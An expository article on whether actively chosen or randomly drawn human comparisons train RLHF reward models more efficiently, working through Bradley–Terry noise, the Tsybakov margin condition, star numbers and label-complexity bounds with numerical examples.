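# Active versus random collection of human comparisons for reward models, and how noise and margin conditions decide between them

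## Human comparisons as noisy classification

A reward model, usually a neural network, takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for how good people would find the response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these scores to train a language model to produce high-scoring responses. They fit the reward model's scores to thousands of human comparisons, in each of which an annotator sees a prompt with two responses and says which is better.

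In passive, or random, collection, the developer draws pairs for people to compare at random from a fixed source, such as logged prompts with two sampled responses each. In active querying, the developer uses the labels collected so far to choose the next pairs, hoping to reach the same quality with fewer labels. Whether this works depends a good deal on how noisy the judgments are, and especially on how many pairs are close to a tie. Statistical learning theory can state that dependence exactly if each comparison is treated as a classification problem with an unreliable label.

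### How comparisons become a reward model

In one example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback, two models were asked who the South African president is. One answered "Jacob Zuma"; the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking for recent changes. The annotator preferred the second answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) use this example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the statistics of the method. They give the usual reason for collecting comparisons, which is that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

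Developers usually turn verdicts into scores by assuming the Bradley–Terry model. In this model, each response has an unobserved true reward, and the reward gap g is the reward of the first response minus that of the second. The chance that an annotator prefers the first response is the logistic function of the gap, 1/(1 + e^(−g)). A gap of 0 gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training then fits the reward function that makes the observed verdicts most probable. In practice, the developer takes a pretrained language model and replaces its last layer with one that outputs a single score. If the score is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and response, training is a logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. Adding the same constant to every reward changes no prediction, so comparisons cannot reveal the absolute level of the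 rewards.

Pairs cost almost nothing to generate, but human labels are expensive. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) puts the cost of a human comparison at about $1.30 to $1.55, counting only annotators' labour. A synthetic comparison, in which one language model writes the conversation and another judges it, cost between one and two cents. At those prices, $15,000 buys roughly ten thousand human comparisons. A developer can therefore afford far more pairs than labels, as active querying requires.

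### A pair as an example to classify

A human comparison can be treated as a classification example in which the prompt and both responses form the object and the annotator's verdict is the label. The preference probability η is the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers the first response. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) identifies η with the choice probability in classical models of paired comparison. The margin is m = 2η − 1, and its absolute value ranges from 0 for an exact tie to 1 for unanimous preference.

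The definition combines noise from indifference with noise from disagreement between annotators. A pair has η = 0.5 if every annotator is indifferent, but also if half of them strongly prefer one response and half strongly prefer the other. A single verdict from a random annotator is not enough to distinguish these cases, and distinguishing them would not help predict the next random annotator's verdict.

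A classifier here is any rule that picks a winner for each pair. A reward model defines one in which the response with the higher score wins. The best possible classifier picks the first response when η is above one half and the second when it is below. Even this classifier sometimes disagrees with annotators, because annotators disagree with each other. Theorists therefore measure a classifier by its excess error ε, which is how much more often it disagrees with annotators than the best possible classifier does.

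If 80% of annotators prefer the first response in a pair, the best classifier disagrees with 20% of them and a classifier with the wrong sign disagrees with 80%. The wrong sign therefore adds 0.6 to the error rate on that pair, which is the absolute margin |m|. On a 51–49 pair it adds 0.02, and on an exact tie it adds nothing. Tsybakov (2004), in *Optimal Aggregation of Classifiers in Statistical Learning*, writes the total excess error as an integral, the average over all pairs of a quantity that equals |m| where the classifier differs from the best classifier and 0 where they agree.

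Misjudging a near-tie therefore does little harm, but judging it correctly takes many labels. Telling a 52.5% preference from a coin flip by majority vote takes on the order of 1/m² labels, here 400, or more than $500 at the prices above. A wrong answer would raise the expected error on that pair by only 0.05. Much of the theory of noisy classification concerns how a learner can avoid using so many labels on such pairs.

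A reward model can also fail to reach the best possible classifier even with unlimited labels. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no assignment of scores reproduces all three preferences. The best-in-class error, ν, is the lowest rate of disagreement with annotators that any model in the chosen class can reach. Many theorems assume the class contains the best possible classifier, in which case ν is the rate of disagreement that annotator noise makes unavoidable.

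### Random draws, pools and composed pairs

Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, describe the standard form of active querying, which they call pool-based. The learner starts with a large pool of unlabelled examples and requests labels one at a time, using the labels it has received to choose the next example. When its label budget runs out, it outputs a classifier. A passive learner receives the same number of labels on randomly drawn examples. Excess error is measured for both learners on fresh pairs from the original source, even if the pairs the active learner chose to label are unrepresentative of that source.

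The label complexity is the number of labels a method needs to bring its excess error down to ε with a stated probability, say 95%. The minimax label complexity is the number of labels the best method needs on the worst problem in a stated class. A minimax rate describes how the guaranteed excess error changes as the number of labels grows. This standard is cautious, since a particular dataset may be much easier than the worst case.

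Hanneke and Yang assume an inexhaustible pool. This is nearly true for text, because a language model can keep sampling responses, and sixteen responses to one prompt already give 120 pairs. But a learner that picks from a pool can only use pairs that turn up in it. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, study a more powerful learner that constructs its own pairs. Their algorithm finds a difference in features that would cut the set of remaining candidate reward functions roughly in half, then constructs two options with that difference and asks about them.

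That second step is difficult for language because it requires mapping a point in feature space back to a readable response, and the desired point may not correspond to a sensible one. Ge and colleagues acknowledge the common complaint that composed queries are uninterpretable, and answer that other researchers have generated informative artificial examples for text classification. They also concede that learning from composed queries, with no source distribution in mind, may generalize poorly. Both objections matter for a reward model, since an annotator's verdict on two garbled responses is weak evidence about the responses users will see. Sampling many responses per prompt and choosing among them is the safer compromise, and formally it is still selection from a pool.

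### The Tsybakov condition

Since near-ties cause the difficulty, a theory needs to say how common they are. The Tsybakov condition does this with two numbers, a constant C and a margin exponent β. The share of pairs with absolute margin at most t must satisfy

P(|m| ≤ t) ≤ C · t^β for every t > 0.

A larger β means that pairs become rare more quickly as the margin approaches zero. Halving t halves the permitted share of near-ties when β = 1 and quarters it when β = 2. The bound is only an upper limit, so data that satisfy it for one β also satisfy it for every smaller β.

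The condition goes back to *Smooth Discrimination Analysis*, in which Mammen and Tsybakov (1999) studied how to tell which of two probability densities produced an observation. They bounded the size of the region where the two densities are nearly equal. The exponent is 1 if the difference between the densities passes through zero with a nonzero slope, which they suggested may be the most interesting case. Tsybakov restated the condition in terms of η and called exponent 1 "a typical intermediate case". Ge and colleagues applied the condition to pairwise preferences, as did Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*.

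The literature writes the same exponent in several ways, and α has two meanings. In Tsybakov's work and in Audibert and Tsybakov's *Fast Learning Rates for Plug-in Classifiers* (2007), α is the β used here. Hanneke and Yang, Ge and colleagues, and Luo and colleagues write the exponent as α/(1 − α), so their α equals β/(1 + β). From here on, α has this second meaning. A third parameter, κ, equals 1/α, or (1 + β)/β. Most of these authors also use |η − 1/2| instead of |m|, which is twice as large; this changes C but not β. Ge and colleagues use η for the chance that a label contradicts the true preference, so their η approaches one half from below at a tie.

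| Case | β | α | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | 0 | 0 | ∞ |
| Near-ties common | 1/2 | 1/3 | 3 |
| Share of near-ties proportional to t | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Near-ties rare | 2 | 2/3 | 3/2 |
| Bounded (Massart) noise | ∞ | 1 | 1 |

At β = 0 the condition excludes nothing, because a share can never exceed 1. At the other extreme is bounded noise, where every pair's absolute margin exceeds some fixed positive m₀. Such data satisfy the inequality for every finite β, with C = m₀^(−β), and by convention they are assigned β = ∞. Bounded noise still allows 40% of annotators to dissent on every pair, as long as the dissenting share never exceeds 40%.

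The parameters α and κ relate a classifier's excess error to the share of pairs on which it names the wrong winner. Suppose that share is D. Pairs with margins of t or less make up at most C · t^β of all pairs, and each of the other misclassified pairs contributes more than t to the excess error, so the excess error is at least t · (D − C · t^β). Choosing the t that maximizes this bound, as Tsybakov does in his proof, shows that the excess error is at least a constant times D^κ. A classifier with excess error ε therefore names the wrong winner on at most a constant times ε^α of the pairs.

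At β = 1, that relation allows a classifier to get many pairs wrong with little excess error. If absolute margins are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a classifier gets every pair with a margin below 0.14 wrong, it errs on 14% of all pairs, but its excess error is only about 1%. *Rates of Convergence in Active Learning* (Hanneke, 2011) starts from this relation and assumes directly that classifiers close to the best in their class differ from one another on few pairs. The natural pairs for an active learner to query are those on which good candidates still differ, and α controls how fast this set shrinks as the candidates improve.

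The margin condition also helps a passive learner. Luo and colleagues prove a bound on regret, the true reward lost by choosing the learned model's top-ranked response instead of the best one. Without a margin condition, regret is at most a constant times the cube root of the reward model's mean squared error. With it, the exponent rises from 1/3 to 1/(3 − 2α), which is 1/2 when α = 1/2. At that value, a hundredfold reduction in squared error cuts the bound by a factor of 10, compared with about 4.6 without the condition. Because this holds for any estimator, a margin condition favors active querying only if active querying gains more from it than random collection does.

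The margin condition does not limit how complicated the best classifier can be. Theorems add a separate assumption for that, often on the smoothness s of η, meaning how gradually the preference probability varies with the features of a pair. In Audibert and Tsybakov's analysis, the margin condition does not narrow the range of possible functions η and changes only how much errors matter where η is near one half.

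### Why ordinary Bradley–Terry data have β = 1

For reward models β has a concrete reading, because the Bradley–Terry formula ties margins to reward gaps. Putting the logistic function into the definition of the margin gives

m = 2/(1 + e^(−g)) − 1 = (e^g − 1)/(e^g + 1) = tanh(g/2).

The hyperbolic tangent (tanh) is almost linear near zero, so for small gaps the absolute margin is about half the absolute gap. A gap of 0.1 gives a margin of 0.05, and a gap of 1 gives 0.46. The absolute margin levels off towards 1 as gaps grow, but this does not affect near-ties.

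An absolute margin of at most t therefore means an absolute gap of at most ln((1 + t)/(1 − t)), which is roughly 2t. The share of pairs with margins of at most t is then the share with gaps of at most about 2t. This rescaling changes C but not the power, so β is also the power with which reward gaps become rarer near zero. Luo and colleagues prove the direction from margins to gaps in a lemma that compares the best response to a prompt with the alternatives. The calculation above works in both directions and for any source of pairs.

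The power depends on the preference probability passing through one half with a finite, nonzero slope, not on the logistic shape. Luo and colleagues also get the same power for the Thurstone model, which replaces the logistic function with the normal distribution's cumulative curve. Hanneke notes that the noise parameter can reflect either how few examples lie near the boundary or how quickly η changes there. Bradley–Terry fixes how quickly η changes, so only the number of examples near the boundary can vary.

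Suppose the gaps have a probability density that is continuous around zero, with a positive and finite value p at zero. For small u and t, the share of pairs with absolute gap below u is then about 2pu, and the share with absolute margin below t is about 4pt. The Tsybakov condition therefore holds with β = 1, which gives α = 1/2 and κ = 2. It fails for any larger β, because the share with margin below t shrinks only in proportion to t.

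For most sources of pairs, the density of the reward gap at zero should be positive and finite. If two responses to a prompt are drawn independently from the same language model, and their rewards have density f, then the gap's density at zero is the integral of f squared, which is always positive and is finite unless rewards cluster very sharply around some value. For normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 1, this density is 0.28, and about 11% of pairs have preference probabilities between 45% and 55%.

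Pairing a strong model with a weak one improves C but leaves β at 1. If the strong model's average reward is higher by 2, with the same spread, the density of the reward difference at zero falls to 0.10. Near-ties become almost three times rarer, but the share of pairs with a difference smaller than t still shrinks in proportion to t.

Four made-up sources show what it takes to move β. In the first, gaps spread evenly between −2 and 2. In the second, they cover the same range but their density falls linearly to nothing at zero. The third has no absolute gap below 0.5, perhaps because someone removed the close pairs. In the fourth, 10% of pairs are exact ties and the rest follow the first source. Bradley–Terry gives these shares of near-ties:

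| Source of pairs | \|m\| ≤ 0.2 | \|m\| ≤ 0.1 | \|m\| ≤ 0.05 | \|m\| ≤ 0.01 | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 20.3% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 1.0% | 1 |
| Density falls to nothing at zero | 4.1% | 1.0% | 0.25% | 0.01% | 2 |
| No absolute gap below 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | ∞ |
| 10% exact ties | 28.2% | 19.0% | 14.5% | 10.9% | 0 |

The even spread is already noisy, because the best possible classifier disagrees with a random annotator on 28% of its pairs. The third source has bounded noise, because its smallest absolute margin is 0.24, which means at least 62% of annotators agree on each pair.

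The fourth source violates the margin condition for every β > 0, because at least 10% of its pairs are near-ties however small t gets, while t^β shrinks to zero. Audibert and Tsybakov count only pairs with 0 < |m| ≤ t, since a wrong sign on an exact tie adds no excess error, and under their version this source has β = 1 again. That version works for labels drawn at random, but an active learner may still use up its queries on the ties, so it matters which version a theorem assumes.

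Real annotators also do not fit the Bradley–Terry assumption exactly. If they differ only in care, so that each one's gap is the common gap multiplied by a personal reliability factor, the margin near zero is still proportional to the common gap and β does not change. If they differ in values, a pair can be an exact tie in the population although no individual is undecided, as when half the annotators see a gap of +2 and the other half a gap of −2. Liu and colleagues point out that the standard model assumes all annotators share one preference mechanism. Where that assumption fails, the reward gaps of a single fitted model no longer determine how many near-ties there are, and β has to describe the margins themselves.

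## How much active querying can save in theory

Suppose that each comparison pairs a long answer with a short one, and that people prefer the long answer whenever the question's complexity x, measured from 0 to 1, exceeds some threshold θ. Predicting their preferences then requires only finding θ. Real preferences depend on much more than one number, but this example shows the largest saving that active querying can offer and why noise reduces it.

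### Searching for a threshold

If annotators never err, a developer who labels n random pairs learns that θ lies between the most complicated question on which the short answer won and the least complicated one on which the long answer won. That gap is about 2/n wide on average, so narrowing it to 0.001 takes about 2,000 labels. Binary search needs 10, because each label on a question at the midpoint of the remaining interval cuts that interval in half. Price and Zhou (2023), in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning*, give this as the standard example of an exponential improvement, since the number of labels needed to narrow the gap to ε grows with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε.

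Noise breaks plain binary search, because one wrong answer discards the half that contains θ and the search never returns to it. The simplest fix is to ask several annotators about each midpoint and take the majority answer. If 60% of annotators answer correctly at every midpoint, about 160 labels per midpoint make all ten majority votes correct with 95% probability. This requires about 160 times as many labels as a search without noise, but the total still grows only slowly as the developer asks for more accuracy.

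A method that needs fewer queries keeps a weight for every candidate threshold and asks about the point where the weights on the two sides balance. After each answer, it lowers the weights of the candidates that disagree; Price and Zhou multiply them by about 0.82. A wrong answer lowers the weight of the true threshold, but later answers restore it. Asking only at the single most informative point works well if mistakes are independent, but if they cluster, the learner may keep asking about exactly the points where the labels are misleading. Price and Zhou therefore spread the queries over a set of informative points. Human comparisons can have this problem if annotators reliably favour a trait that the reward model cannot represent, because asking more of them about the same pair only confirms a preference that the model cannot fit.

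### Why labels pile up near the threshold

Both repairs need few labels only if the margin stays away from zero. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the margin shrinks to zero as x approaches θ, because people become indifferent. Suppose the absolute margin equals the distance from θ. A majority vote at distance h then takes on the order of 1/h² labels: 16 at a distance of 1/4, 64 at 1/8, 256 at 1/16 and 1,024 at 1/32. Each halving of the distance quadruples the number of labels, so about three quarters of all labels go to the last midpoint. If a vote is still undecided after 1/h² labels, the midpoint is probably within about h of θ, and the search can stop there.

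The learner queries the least informative pairs because only those pairs still help locate θ. The method works anyway because mistakes on these pairs add little excess error. A threshold misplaced by h misjudges only pairs with margins between 0 and h, and if x is spread evenly, the excess error is h²/2. With n labels, the learner can locate the threshold to within about n^(−1/2), so the excess error falls to about 1/n.

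A random sample of n pairs puts only about 2nh labels within h of the threshold. A vote requires 1/h² such labels, so n must be of order 1/h³, and the excess error falls only as n^(−2/3). *An Analysis of Active Learning With Uniform Feature Noise* (2015) derives the passive rate this way, from the number of random points that fall between two possible thresholds.

Castro and Nowak (2008), in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, proved the general version. They let the margin grow as the distance from θ to the power κ − 1, which makes their κ the same as the noise parameter κ. The best excess error that any method can guarantee after n labels is then of the order

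- n^(−κ/(2κ−1)) for random collection, and
- n^(−κ/(2κ−2)) for active querying.

At κ = 2, passive error falls as n^(−2/3) and active error as n^(−1), as in the calculation above. At κ = 3, where η is flat around the threshold, the rates are n^(−3/5) and n^(−3/4). As κ grows, both rates approach n^(−1/2) and the advantage of active querying disappears, because queries near the threshold reveal almost nothing about which direction it lies in. As κ approaches 1, passive error falls almost as 1/n, while active error falls faster than any fixed power of n.

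Castro and Nowak regard κ = 2 as the case most likely to arise in practice, because errors in measuring the features smooth η so that it crosses one half with a nonzero slope. The Bradley–Terry formula also gives κ = 2, but for a different reason.

Their analysis also covers curved boundaries in several features. Both denominators then grow by the same amount ρ, which is larger for rougher boundaries and more features. Passive and active learning both need more labels as ρ grows, but the ratio between them stays at ε^(−1/κ). With κ = 2, ρ = 1 and constants of one, reaching an excess error of 0.01 takes 10,000 random labels or 1,000 chosen ones, compared with 1,000 and 100 with one feature.

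These rates describe the best possible method, and a poor active method can do worse than random collection. Castro and Nowak were partly responding to reports of active learners that did well with a few labels but then fell behind random collection, apparently because the first answers had misdirected later queries.

### Classes that are hard to search

Solving the two rates for n, with α = 1/κ, gives label complexities of order ε^(−(2−α)) for random collection and ε^(−(2−2α)) for active querying. However, binary search depends on a special property of thresholds, that one answer can rule out half of the candidates, and a reward model is far richer than a threshold.

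If people instead prefer the long answer only for questions within a narrow band of complexity, choosing the questions cleverly does not help, even without noise. Until the learner happens to ask about a question inside the band, every comparison favours the short answer and rules out little more than the complexity level tested. With 1,000 possible positions for the band, the learner may have to try nearly all of them.

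Hanneke and Yang measure this difficulty with the star number. It is the size of the largest set of pairs for which the class contains a base classifier and, for each pair in the set, another classifier that differs from the base on that pair and no other in the set. For thresholds it is 2, because the answers to one question just below the threshold and one just above can each be changed alone, but changing the answer to a question further out also changes the answer to the nearer one. For bands it is infinite, because a thin enough band can contain any one of arbitrarily many questions and exclude the rest. If every band must be at least 0.1 wide, the star number is between 20 and 22. *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data* (2025) gives a star number of 2d for rules that compare one of d features with a cut-off.

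Linear classifiers have an infinite star number even in two dimensions. If the points lie on a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from all the others. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, use this construction to show that the linear problem contains the band problem. The construction also applies to reward models whose score is a weighted sum of features. The winner they predict depends on which side of a plane through the origin the difference in features lies. With three or more features, fixing one coordinate of that difference produces lines in any position, so the star number is again infinite. It is also infinite for any neural network that can reproduce such scores.

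When labels have no noise, the star number determines how much a learner that picks queries from a pool can save. Hanneke and Yang proved that the label complexity grows as log(1/ε) if the star number is finite and as 1/ε, no better than random collection, if it is infinite. A learner that composes its own queries can sometimes do better in the infinite case. Wang and Dughmi, who also assume noiseless labels, show that such a learner needs only about log(1/ε) labels for linear classifiers in two dimensions, because it can ask about points off the circle, but that it gains nothing on bands.

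The star number describes the worst possible source of pairs. For a given source, theorists often use the disagreement coefficient instead. Collect all classifiers in the class that differ from the best one on at most a share r of pairs, and find the share of pairs on which at least two of them disagree with each other. The coefficient is the largest ratio of that share to r. Thresholds within r of the best one disagree only on an interval of width 2r, so for evenly spread questions the coefficient is 2. Hanneke gives two further examples in his 2011 paper:

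- For bands it is 4 if the true band is wide, but 100 if the band covers only 1% of questions, because once r exceeds 0.01 a competing band can sit anywhere.
- For linear classifiers through the origin, with points spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, it lies between about 0.8√d and 3.1√d. With 100 dimensions that is between 8 and 31.

Many active learners skip pairs on which all remaining good candidates agree, and the coefficient determines how many they can skip. Under the margin condition, a candidate with excess error below ε differs from the best classifier on at most about ε^α of the pairs. The share of pairs on which any two such candidates disagree is then at most about the coefficient times ε^α. At α = 1/2, ε = 0.01 and a coefficient of 2, that is 20% of the pairs, so the learner can skip about four random pairs out of five. At a coefficient of 10, the bound reaches 100%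 and no longer guarantees that the learner can skip any pairs.

Active querying can succeed even when the disagreement coefficient is large. Price and Zhou describe a class of N candidates in which some questions each test for one candidate, and another log₂ N questions each give one binary digit of the correct candidate's number. With N = 1,024, ten of these binary questions identify the candidate. A learner guided only by disagreement cannot distinguish the two types, so it chooses almost at random for roughly the first hundred queries. Price and Zhou's method needs at most about log N times the fewest queries possible for the actual distribution of pairs. But this result requires the target ε to be at least some constant times the best-in-class error. Human annotators often disagree on a quarter or more of all verdicts, so any ε that met this condition would be too lenient to be useful.

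### The saving is largest at α = 1/2

Before Hanneke and Yang, the known bounds for noisy labels followed the noiseless pattern: savings for classes with a finite star number, and none for the others. Their theorem for Tsybakov noise breaks this pattern. They assume that the class contains the best possible classifier and has a finite VC dimension d, which is the largest number of pairs that its classifiers can label in every possible combination. (For scores that are weighted sums of p features, d is p.) Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the label complexities are

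- d · ε^(−(2−α)) for random collection;
- d · ε^(−(2−2α)) for active querying if α is at most 1/2, whatever the star number;
- for α above 1/2, still ε^(−(2−2α)) times a factor that depends on d and the star number if the latter is finite, but d/ε if it is infinite.

The formal statement has separate cases for α below 1/2 and α above 1/2. Both expressions give 1/ε when α is exactly 1/2, and Hanneke and Yang include it in their discussion of the first case.

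The saving is the passive figure divided by the active one. For α up to 1/2, it is ε^(−α). Above 1/2, it keeps growing with α as ε^(−α) if the star number is finite, but shrinks as ε^(−(1−α)) if the star number is infinite. In the infinite case, the saving therefore peaks at α = 1/2, which is where ordinary Bradley–Terry data fall. The table shows the saving for ε = 0.01, with d, the star-number factor and all constants set to one.

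| β | α | Random labels | Active labels, finite star number | Active labels, infinite star number | Saving, finite | Saving, infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 2,154 | 464 | 464 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 464 | 22 | 100 | 22 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 251 | 6 | 100 | 40 | 2.5 |
| ∞ | 1 | 100 | logarithmic | 100 | near-exponential | 1 |

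In the rows where β is above 1, the saving for an infinite star number falls because random collection needs fewer labels while active querying still needs 100. On these figures, a developer who makes near-ties rarer, raising β from 1 to 2, would cut the labels needed for random collection by more than half and leave the worst-case number for active querying unchanged. Cleaner data weaken the case for active querying here, the opposite of what binary search suggests.

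The peak comes from how the learner divides its effort. In Hanneke and Yang's strategy, the learner draws a pair and collects labels until the majority is clear. (In their model, a second request for the same label returns the same answer, so the strategy uses labels of very similar pairs instead; a developer can ask another annotator.) If this takes too many labels, the learner drops the pair. As it draws more pairs, it drops unclear ones sooner, so the large samples contain only clear cases.

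Setting β and the constants to one gives a rough estimate of the labels needed. Pairs with margins near m make up a share of about m. Choosing the wrong winner for such a pair incurs a loss of m, so the classifier can be wrong on a share ε/m of all pairs at that level. Reaching that share takes a random sample of about m/ε pairs. About m²/ε of these have margins near m, and each needs a vote of 1/m² labels, so every margin level takes about 1/ε labels in total. With ε = 0.01, the learner settles about a hundred clear pairs with one label each, and about one pair with a margin near 0.1 with a hundred labels.

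If β is below 1, near-ties are more common and take up most of the votes. If β is above 1, most of the votes go to clear pairs. A finite star number lets the learner infer most of the clear verdicts from others, but with an infinite one it may have to collect nearly all of them, which takes 1/ε votes. At β = 1, near-ties and clear pairs take about the same number of votes.

This is a worst case over all sources of pairs. Hanneke showed in 2011 that the saving can keep growing above α = 1/2, even for linear classifiers, on a source with a moderate disagreement coefficient. It is hard to know whether a real collection of prompts and responses resembles the evenly covered sphere or the worst-case circle.

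When the star number is infinite, the saving from active querying also requires the margin condition to hold on the pairs themselves. Hanneke and Yang give examples that satisfy only the weaker assumption that near-optimal classifiers in the class differ on few pairs, and in these examples active querying improves on random collection by at most constant and logarithmic factors. Random collection needs roughly the same number of labels under either assumption, so the distinction matters only for active querying.

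### What the missing constants can do

At α = 1/2, the simplified formulas give 1,000 random labels against 100 active ones for ε = 0.01, and 32 against 10 for ε = 0.1. If the best possible classifier disagrees with annotators on 28% of pairs, these targets mean total disagreement of 29% and 38%. Active querying therefore reduces the number of labels by a factor of ten for a developer who wants a predictor close to the best possible, but only by a factor of about three for one who would accept a crude predictor.

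At α = 1/2, both label counts are proportional to the VC dimension d, so d doesn't affect their ratio, but it does affect how much money active querying can save. With d = 100 and ε = 0.01, the counts become 100,000 labels for random sampling and 10,000 for active querying.

The constant C in the margin condition does not cancel. Hanneke and Yang express it as a number a, which multiplies the passive bill once and the active bill twice, so the saving at α = 1/2 is proportional to 1/(a√ε). Converting their notation gives a = 2√C. Since every pair has an absolute margin of at most 1, C cannot be below 1 and a cannot be below 2. For the earlier example of two responses with normally distributed rewards, C is about 1.13 and a about 2.1. The calculation then gives:

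| Excess error ε | Random labels | Active labels | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, constants of one | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.01, a = 2.1 | 2,100 | 450 | 4.7 |
| 0.1, constants of one | 32 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 0.1, a = 2.1 | 67 | 45 | 1.5 |

If near-ties were four times as common at every small margin, a would double and the saving would halve again. At ε = 0.1, the saving would then become a loss. A learner could always avoid that loss by labeling random pairs, but it would gain nothing from active querying.

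The logarithmic factors could be worse. Hanneke and Yang's upper bounds for active querying contain up to the fourth power of log(d/(εδ)), where δ is the permitted chance of failure. For d = 100, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that logarithm is about 12, so even its first power would cancel a tenfold saving. Hanneke and Yang believe better proofs could reduce these factors. Their matching lower bounds also require a ≥ 4, which at α = 1/2 restricts them to ε below about 0.0026. So at ε = 0.01 or 0.1, the theorem indicates the direction and rough size of the saving but does not guarantee a particular ratio.

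For twenty years, the best general upper bound for random collection exceeded the lower bound by a logarithmic factor, roughly two at α = 1/2 and ε = 0.01. *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) removed this factor by showing that the optimal number of random labels is proportional to ε^(−(2−α)) · (d + log(1/δ)). The paper's algorithm separates the data into regions of different noisiness and limits the error in each one, whereas the standard method picks the classifier that disagrees with the fewest labels overall. The result leaves the exponent unchanged but slightly strengthens the baseline that active querying has to beat. Even with random labels, a learner can gain something by treating noisy and clear pairs differently.

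The exponents also assume that the margin condition holds, and exact ties can remove the saving altogether. Castro and Nowak's method requires the noise parameters in advance, although later methods adapt to them. The comparison allows η to have any shape compatible with the margin condition. A learner given the logistic formula can locate a threshold from clear pairs far away from it, and random collection then achieves the same exponent as active querying.

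### Without the margin condition

If nothing limits the share of near-ties, the only remaining measure of noise is the best-in-class error ν. Matti Kääriäinen proved in 2006 a lower bound of order ν²/ε² on the number of labels active querying needs, and Alina Beygelzimer and colleagues refined it in 2009. In the form that Price and Zhou quote, any active learner needs at least on the order of d · ν²/ε² labels on some problem in the class.

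*Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026), which adapts the argument to another class, explains that it reduces learning to finding out which way a coin is biased. Suppose ν = 0.3 and ε = 0.01, annotators are unanimous on 40% of pairs, and the other 60% are near-ties that all lean the same unknown way, with a margin of 1/60. Even the best classifier then disagrees with annotators on about 30% of pairs. Getting the lean wrong adds 0.6 × 1/60 = 0.01 to the error. Finding the lean takes about 60² = 3,600 labels, whichever near-ties the learner picks, because each one is a toss of the same slightly biased coin.

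Random collection needs about 6,000 labels and wastes 40% of them on the unanimous pairs. Active querying avoids pairs whose answer is already obvious, which in this example reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of 1/(2ν), or about 1.7. It cannot make each label on the disputed pairs more informative.

Random collection needs on the order of d · ν/ε² labels when ν is well above ε. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026) proves the optimal rates for random collection, from noiseless labels to heavy noise. The older bound for the standard method was worse by a factor of log(1/ν) in its main term. That factor is only about 1.2 at ν = 0.3, so the improvement barely changes the random-collection baseline for human comparisons.

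Until recently, nobody knew whether active querying could always reach the lower figure. The general upper bounds multiplied ν²/ε² by the disagreement coefficient or a similar quantity. When the star number is infinite, this multiplier can be as large as 1/ν, which cancels the saving. With ν = 0.3, for example, it raises 900 labels back to 3,000. Hanneke and Yang had removed the multiplier for classes that contain the best possible classifier, but left the general case open.

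Hanneke (2025) proved in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* that, for every class of classifiers, the leading term in the optimal number of queries is smaller than the one for passive learning by a factor proportional to ν, the error rate of the best classifier in the class. This term does not include the disagreement coefficient. The result holds even if no model in the class matches the best possible classifier, as when people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

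With constants of one and ν = 0.3, random collection needs 3,000 labels to reach ε = 0.01, and active querying needs 900. Halving ε quadruples both numbers, so active querying needs about 3.3 times fewer labels whatever accuracy the developer wants. A smaller ν would increase the saving, but annotator noise limits how small ν can be.

The leading term in Hanneke's result is the one that dominates when ε is small. Hanneke and Yang proved that an active learner also needs at least about 1/ε labels if the star number is infinite, and random collection has a similar extra term. At ε = 0.01 this adds 100 labels to each total, making them 3,100 for random collection and 1,000 for active querying. At ε = 0.1 the leading terms are only 30 and 9, and the extra 10 labels bring the totals to 40 and 19. The saving drops to a factor of about two because most of the active learner's labels now go to exploring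 the class, which active querying cannot do any faster.

With the same constants, the margin condition at α = 1/2 gives a saving of ε^(−1/2), which exceeds 1/ν only when ε is below ν², or 0.09 for ν = 0.3. A developer who accepts an excess error of 0.1 can expect a factor of two or three under either theory. The margin exponent matters only to a developer who wants a much more accurate model.

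## How tied comparisons remove the saving

One version of the Tsybakov condition counts exact ties as low-margin pairs, and another, preferred by Audibert and Tsybakov, leaves them out. The choice does not change the best possible rate for random collection when η is assumed only to be smooth. Kpotufe, Yuan and Zhao (2022), in *Nuances in Margin Conditions Determine Gains in Active Learning*, proved that the choice can determine whether active querying improves the rate at all.

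### Two conventions, two rates

Their theorems are about nonparametric learning, in which the learner assumes that η is smooth but doesn't assume a formula for it. Each pair is a point with d features between 0 and 1, so d no longer means the VC dimension. Moving a distance h in feature space changes η by at most a constant times h^s, where the smoothness s is at most 1. The pairs must also be spread evenly enough that any small cube containing some of them holds a share of all pairs that is at least a fixed multiple of the cube's volume. The theorems also require sβ to be at most d.

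Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the best excess error that a method can guarantee after n labels is then

- n^(−s(β+1)/(2s+d)) for random collection, under either convention;
- n^(−s(β+1)/(2s+d−sβ)) for active querying, with ties counted;
- n^(−s(β+1)/(2s+d)) for active querying, with ties left out.

Audibert and Tsybakov found the passive rate, and Stanislav Minsker showed in 2012 that active querying beats it when the condition counts ties. The new result, in the third line, equals the passive rate.

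With s = 1, β = 1, d = 8, ε = 0.05 and all constants set to one, random collection needs 20^5 labels, or 3.2 million. Active querying with ties counted needs 20^4.5, or about 716,000, which is 4.5 times fewer. In general the ratio is ε^(−α), which does not depend on smoothness or the number of features. Hanneke and Yang's theorem gives the same saving for α up to 1/2.

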